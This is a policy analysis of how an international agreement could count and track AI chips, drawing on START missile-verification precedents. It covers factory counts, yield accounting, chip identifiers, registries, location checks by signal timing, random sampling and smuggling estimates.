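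Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, has estimated how much of the world's 2025 output at each step went into chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon. For logic and packaging, its figures are shares of capacity at the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

| Step | Main companies | What monitors could count | Share for AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic fabrication | TSMC, with about 90 percent of the most advanced output | Wafers and dies | About 10 percent |
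| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | Memory stacks | About 90 percent |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Finished packages | About 87 percent |
| Server assembly | Many contract manufacturers, such as Foxconn and Quanta | Boards, servers and racks | No estimate |

The logic die is the closest thing to a missile's first stage, since it is the hardest part to make and the chip is useless without it. According to Scher and Thiergart, fewer than 20 fabs make the latest AI chips, but a fab's gate would be a poor place to count the dies. Epoch AI's figures imply that TSMC shipped about 3.4 million advanced wafers in 2025, of which roughly 340,000 were for these AI chips and most of the rest were for phones and computers. Monitors at Votkinsk could tell a short-range missile from an intercontinental one by its length, but wafers for AI chips are the same size as the others.

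Memory is more distinctive because almost all HBM goes into AI chips, but the amount in each chip keeps changing. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has 80 gigabytes, and its newer B300 has 288. A million gigabytes would therefore be enough for 12,500 H100s but only about 3,500 B300s. Monitors could use the memory count to check a declared number of chips but could not calculate the number of chips from memory alone.

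The packaging plant is probably the best place for a gate. It joins logic and memory, so monitors can recognise the result as an AI chip, and it handles little else. A finished package would correspond to a missile in its canister.

A gate there would miss any dies that somebody had diverted on the way from the fab. START had the same weakness with first-stage motors. For chips, the equivalent of the motor account that Soviet negotiators refused would be

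working dies made = dies in finished packages + dies in storage + dies lost or destroyed

Monitors could make the same calculation for memory stacks. A cheater would then have to falsify both accounts so that they matched, and would still need a secret packaging plant to put the parts together.

Counting chips only at server factories would be too late, because the chips have already travelled there, and it would mean watching more companies. But what leaves these factories is large. One of Nvidia's racks holds 72 chips and weighs more than a tonne, so nobody could move it past a monitor unnoticed.

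### Small chips in large numbers

START's monitors could ignore most traffic because it was too small to hold a missile. An AI chip fits in a coat pocket, so monitors at a chip factory would have to check people and parcels as well as vehicles. They would probably also need to seal each tray of chips after counting it.

The companies already have a reason to prevent theft, because each chip is expensive. An H100 cost $34,000 at its release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. But a company's own security doesn't protect against cheating if the company or its government takes the chips.

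The numbers are also far larger than START's. The Soviet Union built dozens of mobile missiles a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, the five largest AI chip designers, which include the Chinese company Huawei, shipped about six million chips in the first nine months of 2024, or 22,000 a day. By late 2025 they had shipped roughly 20 million in total, about 11 million of them in the 15 months starting in October 2024, or 24,000 a day.

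At that rate, missing one chip in a thousand would mean losing nearly 9,000 a year. MIRI's draft would ban any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s outside monitored sites, and 9,000 chips would be enough for more than 500 groups of 16. Even a single data centre holding all 9,000 might be hard to find, because Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably detect only data centres above the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s. An agreement that covered only much larger data centres could tolerate a less accurate count.

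Factories routinely count millions of objects. Chipmakers already test and label their products, so monitors could use the factory's scanners instead of handling each chip. They would need to make sure that the scanners reported every chip, much as American monitors needed to know that the pictures on their screens came from their cameras.

Even an imperfect factory count would improve on what outsiders know now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company accounts, analysts' estimates and news reports because chip companies don't consistently disclose exact sales. For most of its estimates, the highest plausible figure is about twice the lowest. American analysts were in a similar position with Soviet missiles before 1988.

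Sales figures would also be an imprecise check on a factory count. Epoch AI assumes that a logic die leaves the fab about ten weeks before the finished chip is sold, and some chips wait much longer. It cites a report that Nvidia had around 700,000 unsold H200 chips at the end of 2025, about a month of the whole industry's output. Monitors would have to follow chips into warehouses to know whether a gap between the factory count and sales was unsold stock or diverted chips.

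Computing power is growing faster than the number of chips. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. Its earlier figures for the number of chips show much slower growth. Counting chips is therefore easier than the growth in computing power suggests, but each missed chip matters more as chips become more powerful.

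The chip industry does have one object comparable in size to a missile, the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine that fabs use to print circuits on the most advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines, and one can weigh 165 tons. Monitors could count them at ASML's gates almost as START's monitors counted missiles. They would learn which fabs had the machines, but not how many AI chips each fab made.

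Koopmanschap and Barten think a fab that can make the most advanced AI chips is currently too large and complex to keep secret. If they are right, chip monitors have an advantage over START's monitors, who could not rule out secret missile assembly. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this advantage to weaken if smaller amounts of computing power become dangerous, since simpler plants could then make useful chips.

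### Yield and scrap

Chip factories discard a larger share of their output than missile factories normally do, and a cheating company could hide working dies among the rejects. Epoch AI puts the yield, the share of dies that work, at 50 to 85 percent for advanced processes, and packaging ruins a few more.

Suppose a fab makes 10,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, that 70 percent of the dies work, that each package needs two dies, and that 97 percent of packages survive. (These are invented but realistic figures.) The number of finished chips is

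10,000 × 60 × 0.70 × 0.97 ÷ 2 = 203,700

If the company declared a yield of 68 percent, monitors would expect only 197,880 chips. The company could keep the other 5,820 without creating a discrepancy in its records. Monitors would find it hard to dispute the lower figure because yields differ between designs and change as engineers fix problems. Chipmakers also switch off the faulty parts of some dies and sell them in less powerful products, so a die counted as defective may still be useful.

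START counted every canister as full, and MIRI's draft would similarly count broken chips as working until officials had certified their destruction. If this rule also covered dies, monitors would count every die on the wafer and watch the rejects being destroyed, so a company couldn't hide chips by understating its yield.

But anyone who counts the rejected chips can calculate the yield, which companies guard closely because it reveals their costs. As a compromise, the monitors at the plant could see the detailed figures but tell their governments only whether the accounts balanced. The governments would then have less evidence to examine if the monitors reported a problem.

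### Printed numbers, stored keys and physical fingerprints

A count is more useful if monitors can recognise the same chip later. The simplest identifier is a serial number printed on the chip's package, like the production number on a missile. A machine can read it instantly, but anyone with the right tools can grind it off or print it on another chip.

A key stored inside the chip is harder to copy. The factory gives each chip a secret number, called a private key, and monitors record the matching public key. To check a chip, the monitors send it a random number. The chip uses its private key to produce a reply, which the monitors test with the public key. Someone who knows only the public key cannot produce a valid reply.

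Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia's H100 already has a private key, but they doubt it would withstand attack by the most capable governments. If an attacker extracted the key, another device could pass as that chip. The factory might also have kept a copy of the key or put the same key in two chips, like painting K417 on two canisters. Monitors would therefore want to supervise key creation or use chips that generated their own keys.

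A third kind of identity comes from tiny, accidental differences in manufacturing. When a chip is switched on, each cell in one common type of memory settles at 0 or 1. Slight physical differences make most cells tend towards one value or the other, so each chip has its own pattern. Engineers call a circuit that uses such differences a physical unclonable function. The method resembles the ultrasonic fingerprints that American laboratories took from missile casings. It has a similar problem, in that readings vary with temperature and age, but chip designers can correct for much of this variation.

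Because the factory cannot choose a chip's pattern, it cannot deliberately make two chips with the same pattern. But an attacker who learns the pattern may be able to imitate the chip's replies without copying the chip. Monitors also have to record the pattern before the chip leaves the factory, so that they can compare later readings with it.

These methods would work best together. Monitors could scan the printed number on every chip and check keys or patterns during the factory's normal electrical tests. The identity system may not need to resist every attack. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as nuclear inspectors' seals do. For an identity system, this would mean that extracting a key left damage an inspector could find.

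### Matching a chip to its board and server

A chip record could link components the way START linked first stages to canisters. Suppose a factory puts eight chips on board B22 and installs the board in server S9. The record would list the eight chips under B22, and B22 under S9. An inspector could later read S9 on the outside of the server and look up which chips should be inside.

Inspectors could check the chips inside a server more easily than START's inspectors could check a missile's first stage inside its canister, because a working server can pass a challenge to each chip and return the replies. If a chip's reply did not match the record, somebody might have replaced the chip and sent the original elsewhere.

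Repairs would cause many innocent mismatches. Technicians replace failed boards, and factories reuse parts, so owners would have to report changes promptly and account for the old components. Inspectors would also need to open some servers, because a dishonest owner could connect a server to chips in another building and pass on their replies.

### What counts as an AI chip

START's monitors knew which missiles to look for because the treaty listed their dimensions. MIRI's draft defines an AI chip as one designed mainly for AI calculations, with a note that an annex would have to be more precise. Scher and colleagues admit no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced chips. They deal with this by limiting the total computing power of a group of chips, whatever the chips are called. That might work in a data centre, but monitors at a factory have to decide whether to count each product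 before they know how a buyer will use it.

They could look for large amounts of HBM and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. Scher and colleagues think these features easily distinguish today's AI chips from other chips. But a company could try to avoid the definition by using another kind of memory, and some existing AI chips have no HBM.

US export rules, which Scher and Thiergart adopt for simplicity, classify chips by total performance, performance per unit of chip area, and whether the seller markets them for data centres. A performance limit goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, and at that rate a leading chip becomes roughly ten times as powerful in five years. A limit set at today's best chip could eventually cover ordinary consumer products, while raising it could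 let through many chips that once seemed dangerous. MIRI's draft would slow this change by restricting research on better AI chips, but many other proposals would let chips keep improving.

It is not obvious what counts as one chip. *The custom AI ASIC state of play* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Broadcom began shipping a processor that joined four computing dies, an input/output die, and six memory stacks. The processor used a newer manufacturing process than those covered by Epoch AI's 2025 wafer estimates. Depending on the definition, monitors might count it as one AI chip, four, or none.

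START counted each type of missile as a fixed number of warheads, and an agreement on AI chips could similarly count each type of chip as a fixed number of H100-equivalents. Epoch AI already does this in its statistics, counting one Google TPU v7 as about 2.3 H100s. Governments would still have to agree on how to measure performance and assign a number to each new chip design.

### Who would let the monitors in?

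Under START, monitors at the factory gate could not learn the main secret, which was where missiles were located in the field. In chipmaking, the manufacturing process is one of the most valuable secrets, and foreign monitors at a fab could learn things that would help their own country compete. The United States has used export controls to keep some chipmaking knowledge and equipment from China.

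START also gave each side at least a nominal right to monitor a plant in the other's country. An exchange between the United States and China would be less balanced, because the most important plants are in Taiwan. China claims Taiwan as its territory, so Taiwanese leaders would have strong reasons to keep Chinese officials out of TSMC's plants. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan already accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement with the agency and the United States, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is a useful precedent for admitting international inspectors, but it does not show that Taiwan would admit Chinese ones.

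South Korea would have to admit monitors to SK Hynix's and Samsung's memory plants, and the Netherlands would have to admit them to ASML. Under MIRI's draft, neither country would initially have a seat on the council, though their companies would carry much of the burden. The two countries might accept this if the alternative was a halt to production or the loss of foreign customers, but they would probably want a say in the rules.

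The United States would have to accept monitors too, because TSMC is building fabs in Arizona and Micron is an American company. American officials would probably be as cautious about Chinese monitors as they were about Soviet inspectors during the INF negotiations. Monitors could instead stay outside the fabs and count finished packages at the packaging plants. This would protect more secrets but make diverted dies harder to detect.

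China's own plants matter most for American confidence in the count. A system that covered only TSMC and its suppliers would miss Huawei's AI chips, which come through a separate supply chain that developed after US export controls cut off the company's access to TSMC. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's chips made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025, or about half a million.

Chinese leaders might object that monitoring would expose their industry's weaknesses, and that MIRI's rule on chip-making machines would let the United States keep China behind. But monitoring would also give them a more reliable figure for the American chip supply, because most of the chips counted would be American designs. Moscow came to see the monitoring at Votkinsk as one-sided, and the United States could make the same complaint about chip monitoring.

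Waiting could make all these negotiations harder. Ansari warns that chipmaking may not stay so concentrated for long, while some security features a treaty would need are still years from use. He cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. A count based on printed numbers and sealed trays could begin much sooner, while there are still only a few factory gates to watch.

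## Tracking AI chips after they leave the factory

Even a perfect factory count would not show where the chips went afterwards. In *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, Mollman (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive told senators on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

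A researcher interviewed in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* says the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export. START's monitors could not follow a missile's railcar either, so the treaty relied on records, notices, restricted areas and inspections. Each of these has a possible equivalent for chips.

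### Registries and transfer notices

| START | Equivalent for AI chips | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Data base of missiles at each facility | Registry of each chip's identity, owner and site | Millions of entries, mostly for private property |
| Notices of movements | Notices of sales, shipments and repairs | Chips change owners as well as places |
| Restricted areas | Declared data centres | Installed chips rarely need to leave |
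| Data-update inspections | Spot checks of individual chips | A working chip can answer a check from far away |

Resale is the hardest part of keeping a chip registry. If each seller reported only its own sales, there might be nobody who knew where a chip was after it had changed hands three or four times. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends making one body responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be. That body could be the export agency, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

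That advice is for American export controls. China would be very unlikely to let an American agency keep its records, so under a treaty each government would probably run its own registry and share agreed parts of it.

Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia sells a server with eight chips to a company in Brazil. The seller reports the sale before the server leaves, and the buyer reports its arrival. Once the buyer switches the server on, the chips respond to a remote check. If no report of arrival comes within 30 days, officials know that eight chips are missing and who last had them.

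Reports from both ends of a journey are useful because a smuggler may control only one end. For example, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but a registry would let officials compare the two ends chip by chip.

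### Which chips are mobile

Chips in a large data centre are more like missiles in silos than missiles on mobile launchers. They usually stay in place for years, and moving them means dismantling heavy racks. START had to let road launchers leave their bases without notice, because movement protected them from attack. An agreement on chips could require notice of every move without giving up any comparable protection. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in a data centre once, then install cameras to check that none leave.

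Loose chips and servers in shipment are mobile, and they are the easiest to divert. But they are switched off on the way, so they do no computing and monitors cannot check them remotely. Monitors would have to rely on seals, documents and the notices from each end. According to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which cites Reuters, US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert. Companies have also sent employees to follow a production run to its destination and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this practice expensive and open to abuse.

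The closest equivalent to a mobile launcher is a shipping container fitted with racks and cooling. Its owner can connect it to power and a network, run it for some months and then move it elsewhere. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, or perhaps 1.4 kilowatts including the rest of the server and cooling. A container holding 500 H100s would need about 700 kilowatts, which large diesel generators could supply. Sixteen H100s, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty for chips outside monitored sites, would need only about 22 kilowatts, which many ordinary commercial buildings could easily supply.

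Satellites would have as much trouble finding a small group of chips in an office basement as finding a launcher under trees, even though the chips stay in one place. Whether such sites matter depends on what an agreement forbids. Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each might jointly train a large AI model, and that inspectors may therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for buildings.

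### Timing a chip's replies

Inspectors can check a chip's rough location without visiting it, because no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip the same kind of challenge that would confirm its identity at the factory, and times the reply. The chip can be no farther away than

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds puts the chip within 600 kilometres. Signals in optical fibre are about a third slower, which would lower the limit to 400 kilometres. A cautious inspector would still use the larger figure in case the owner had a faster link.

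If the landmark is in Singapore, the chip cannot be in China, because even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away. But it could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. Landmarks in other cities would add more circles, and the chip would have to be where they all overlap. That overlap would still be a region, so this check could not show which building the chip was in or whether it had moved across the street.

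A chip's owner can delay its reply but cannot speed it up, so the chip may seem farther away than it is but never nearer. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the chip is nearby. A slow reply proves little, because busy networks and indirect cable routes also cause delays. The method works less well near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need to receive a reply in about a millisecond to rule China out, and ordinary internet connections may be too slow for that.

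IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early report from an American think tank, compared several methods and judged this one the most promising. It is much less precise than satellite positioning such as GPS, but harder to fake. IAPS also thought a software-only version would be feasible and fairly cheap. CSET is more cautious, calling the cost "feasible but non-trivial" and arguing that the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

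A stolen private key would let a device in a permitted country impersonate a chip that is working elsewhere. Few smugglers could steal a key, but a government might. Software that is secure enough to enforce export controls may therefore be too weak for an arms control agreement.

A smuggled chip might also never respond, in which case officials would know that something was wrong but not where the chip was. CSET proposes sending inspectors to follow up such leads, presumably starting with the last recorded owner.

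### Products and the Chip Security Act

Early forms of chip-tracking technology existed by late 2026. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions a demonstration on Nvidia H100s. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that it had developed technology that could meet some of the requirements Congress was considering, according to the news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

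The industry's public position was more negative. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called mandatory chip tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Representative Bill Foster as saying that Nvidia's staff told him privately they could do it. His account is useful evidence but not a commitment from the company, since Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing and Foster is a cosponsor of the bill.

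Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. In mid-November Congress was still considering whether to include it in the annual defence bill, whose final text was due in December.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's version of the bill, which would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The department could accept pings like those described above, periodic audits at the buyer's site or, according to Newsroom America, a statement from the company. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* adds that chipmakers would have to report possible diversions.

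Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that "periodic" audits might be predictable, so owners could return missing hardware or remove illegal hardware before a visit. START's inspections had the same weakness. Random checks at short notice would be better, and for a chip that can respond remotely, the notice could be a few minutes.

The Act would not create anything like a treaty registry, because it would not cover chips that stay in the United States, which China would most want counted. A chip sold abroad years ago would apparently need no new mechanism unless its owner moved or resold it.

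Some checks need no new hardware. Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* lists methods that officials could introduce in about a year. But officials also have to act on what they learn. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the export agency as extremely short of resources, and CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* reports allegations that senior Commerce officials obstructed investigations.

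### A display in the open for chips

Satellite images could be used to count START's launchers once they were out of their shelters, but an image of a data centre shows only buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. Even with the roof open, the image would show rows of metal cabinets but not the chips inside them.

A site's power supply limits how many chips it can run. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, a site with a 20-megawatt connection could run at most about 14,000 H100s. The limit is rough because newer chips use more power and do far more computing with it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

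A closer equivalent to a display would be a roll-call. One government would name a data centre, and every chip registered there would have to respond within an hour to a challenge from a nearby landmark server. As with START's displays, the host would do most of the work and no inspectors would need to travel. But unlike a photograph of a missile base, which could reveal an extra launcher, a roll-call could reveal only missing chips, because an unregistered chip would receive no challenge.

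A power meter could help find unregistered chips. Suppose a site has 10,000 registered H100s, which should use about 14 megawatts when fully busy, and the meter shows 16. The extra 2 megawatts could power about 1,400 more chips, though other computers or a hot day might also explain the difference. A 10 percent error in the expected figure could hide 1,000 chips. Baker and colleagues include power meters among the sensors that could support an agreement, but say the technical problems of interpreting the readings are still unsolved.

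### What 300 random checks can show

Inspectors do not need to check every chip to test a registry. Suppose 1 percent of the registered chips are missing, and inspectors choose chips at random from the list and ask the owners to prove that they still have them. Each check has a 99 percent chance of finding nothing wrong, so the chance of meeting at least one missing chip in 300 checks is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

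The size of the registry hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample. The figures below use a registry of 7 million chips. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia disclosed that it had shipped about that many Hopper and Blackwell chips by October 2025.

| Share missing | Chips missing from 7 million | Checks for a 95 percent chance of meeting one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 70,000 | About 300 |
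| 0.1 percent | 7,000 | About 3,000 |
| 0.01 percent | 700 | About 30,000 |

Computers could do 30,000 remote checks in a day, far more than START's inspectors could have done in all the treaty's 15 years.

The 300 chips have to come from all over the registry, so checking them in person could mean visiting hundreds of buildings. Checking five full racks of 72, or 360 chips, would take less time, but it would amount to only five independent checks if smugglers had taken whole racks. The chance of finding a missing rack would then be about 5 percent.

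Some chips will fail a check for innocent reasons. If 2 percent are switched off or under repair on a given day (an invented figure), a sample of 300 should include about six of them, along with about three that are missing. Inspectors would need to visit all nine, or at least ask for repair records and test the chips again later.

Inspectors draw their sample from the list of registered chips, so they can never draw a chip that nobody registered, just as START's inspectors could never draw a missile that stayed away from declared bases. If 7 million registered chips were all in place and another 500,000 were in secret data centres, inspectors could check all 7 million without finding a problem.

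Inspectors at declared sites could also pick a chip from a rack and look for it on the list, which would catch unregistered chips hidden among registered ones. People are probably the best sources of information about chips at secret sites. In May 2026 the US Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report chip smuggling, according to a press release from Senator Warner's office (2026). Baker and colleagues point out that whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little new technology, but that their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

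### Chips sold before an agreement

Like START, an agreement on AI chips would have to begin with a list that monitors could not fully check. This one would cover millions of chips already in use. Chipmakers' sales records would be a better starting point than satellite estimates of Soviet missile production were, but they may not show where chips went after the first sale.

Smuggling can make those records very inaccurate. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3 percent of the world's.

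Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. It added up reported cases of chips leaving legal supply chains and adjusted for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000 H100-equivalents. It also estimated how many dealers in China were selling restricted chips and how many chips each sold, which gave about 700,000.

That agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both methods involve a lot of guesswork. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected about a quarter of the diverted computing power, and based that partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. CNAS (2025), an American think tank, had estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. The newsletter ChinaTalk later estimated a total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. But ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the three estimates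 are not independent.

The reported cases add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them account for almost 90 percent of that:

- US prosecutors have charged several people connected with the server maker Supermicro. They allege that the defendants sent $2.5 billion of servers to a front company, which passed them on to China. The indictment explicitly states that $510 million worth reached China.
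- Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports. Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the other 50,000 went to China.

Courts have tested few of these allegations. The evidence is firmer in a much smaller case, where a plea deal indicates that 1,776 H100s from the company Hao Global probably reached China. Megaspeed was also a main subject of the Senate hearing (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). With a working registry, officials would have known which 50,000 chips to ask about.

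A smuggled chip would not necessarily stay hidden under a treaty. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese government could find and declare many of them. Washington could encourage this by promising not to punish anyone for chips on the opening list. The smuggling estimates therefore measure how many chips American records have missed, and the stock China would hide could be much smaller. That hidden stock could also include chips made in China, which never appeared in American records.

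In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began considering licences to sell China chips no more powerful than Nvidia's H200. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could allow sales of up to a million chips. Legal sales leave a record of the first buyer and reduce the incentive to smuggle, but they also increase the number of chips a later agreement would have to cover.

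### Why old chips can become more useful

Hidden chips wear out, as hidden missiles do, and newer chips quickly outperform them. If the world's total computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as sales of new capacity have, a hidden stock's share of it would fall from 3 percent to about 0.5 percent in two years.

Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let the same chips do more. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. Suppose a tenth of the hidden chips fail each year (an invented figure). After two years, the remaining chips could do as much as

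0.9² × 6² ≈ 29

times what the original stock could do at the start. A hidden stock of 660,000 H100s would by then be equivalent to about 19 million of them running the old algorithms.

The calculation assumes that the secret site's operators keep up with the latest methods, which would be harder if an agreement also restricted research. If the agreement is meant to preserve a balance between rivals, an ageing stock of chips becomes less of a threat as everyone else's grows. But the same stock becomes more of a threat each year if the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building an AI system above some dangerous level, as MIRI's draft is. That draft would therefore need a much more complete opening list than START had.

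Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns against relying on chips as the only point of control, partly because of algorithms. It also argues that the grey market is growing faster than regulators can contain it.

### Military and commercial secrets

Registries and inspections could expose where a country does its military computing, how much it has, and which companies rent chips from whom. Inspectors who examined the computing itself might learn about an AI model's design or even steal it. Coe and Vaynman describe this conflict between transparency and security, but here companies' secrets would be at risk as well as military ones.

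The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that even location checks would be dangerous, because attackers could exploit the feature that performs them. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports the bill, replies that the text forbids kill switches and other back doors. However, the passage it quotes says only that nobody may read the bill as requiring a mechanism such as a kill switch. That answers the claim that Congress is demanding one, but any new software on a chip could still have flaws, so independent experts would need to test it.

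Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects instead that a chip's location is uninformative. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company, or it might be training a model for an intermediary with links to China. This is correct, and a timing check would give the same result in both cases. But it also means that the check discloses only the chip's rough region and that a known chip still exists, without touching the owner's data or code.

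Governments could also keep most of a registry's contents secret. Each government could encrypt every entry separately and give the encrypted list to the other side. The other side's inspectors would pick 300 entries at random, and the government would decrypt only those. It could not alter the other entries afterwards, because the other side would already hold the encrypted versions. The inspectors would learn the total number of chips and the details of 300, much as START's inspectors saw only a sample of the bases.

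Checking what chips are used for without exposing secrets is much harder. Baker and colleagues describe devices that both sides would vet in advance. These could intercept the data passing between chips and report only whether it matched the declared work. Some could be added to existing hardware, but many have yet to be built or properly tested. The researchers warn that governments could abuse such monitoring, and suggest limiting it to uses that involve thousands of chips and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. The dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk is a good reason to finish testing these devices before an agreement takes effect.

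Military data centres would probably cause the most trouble. A government might accept cameras at the doors and a count of the racks, but refuse any device connected to the chips. It might also ask to exempt some sites. Negotiators would then need a separate limit on chips at exempt sites and a way to count them as they went in. Otherwise, a government could hide as many chips there as it liked.
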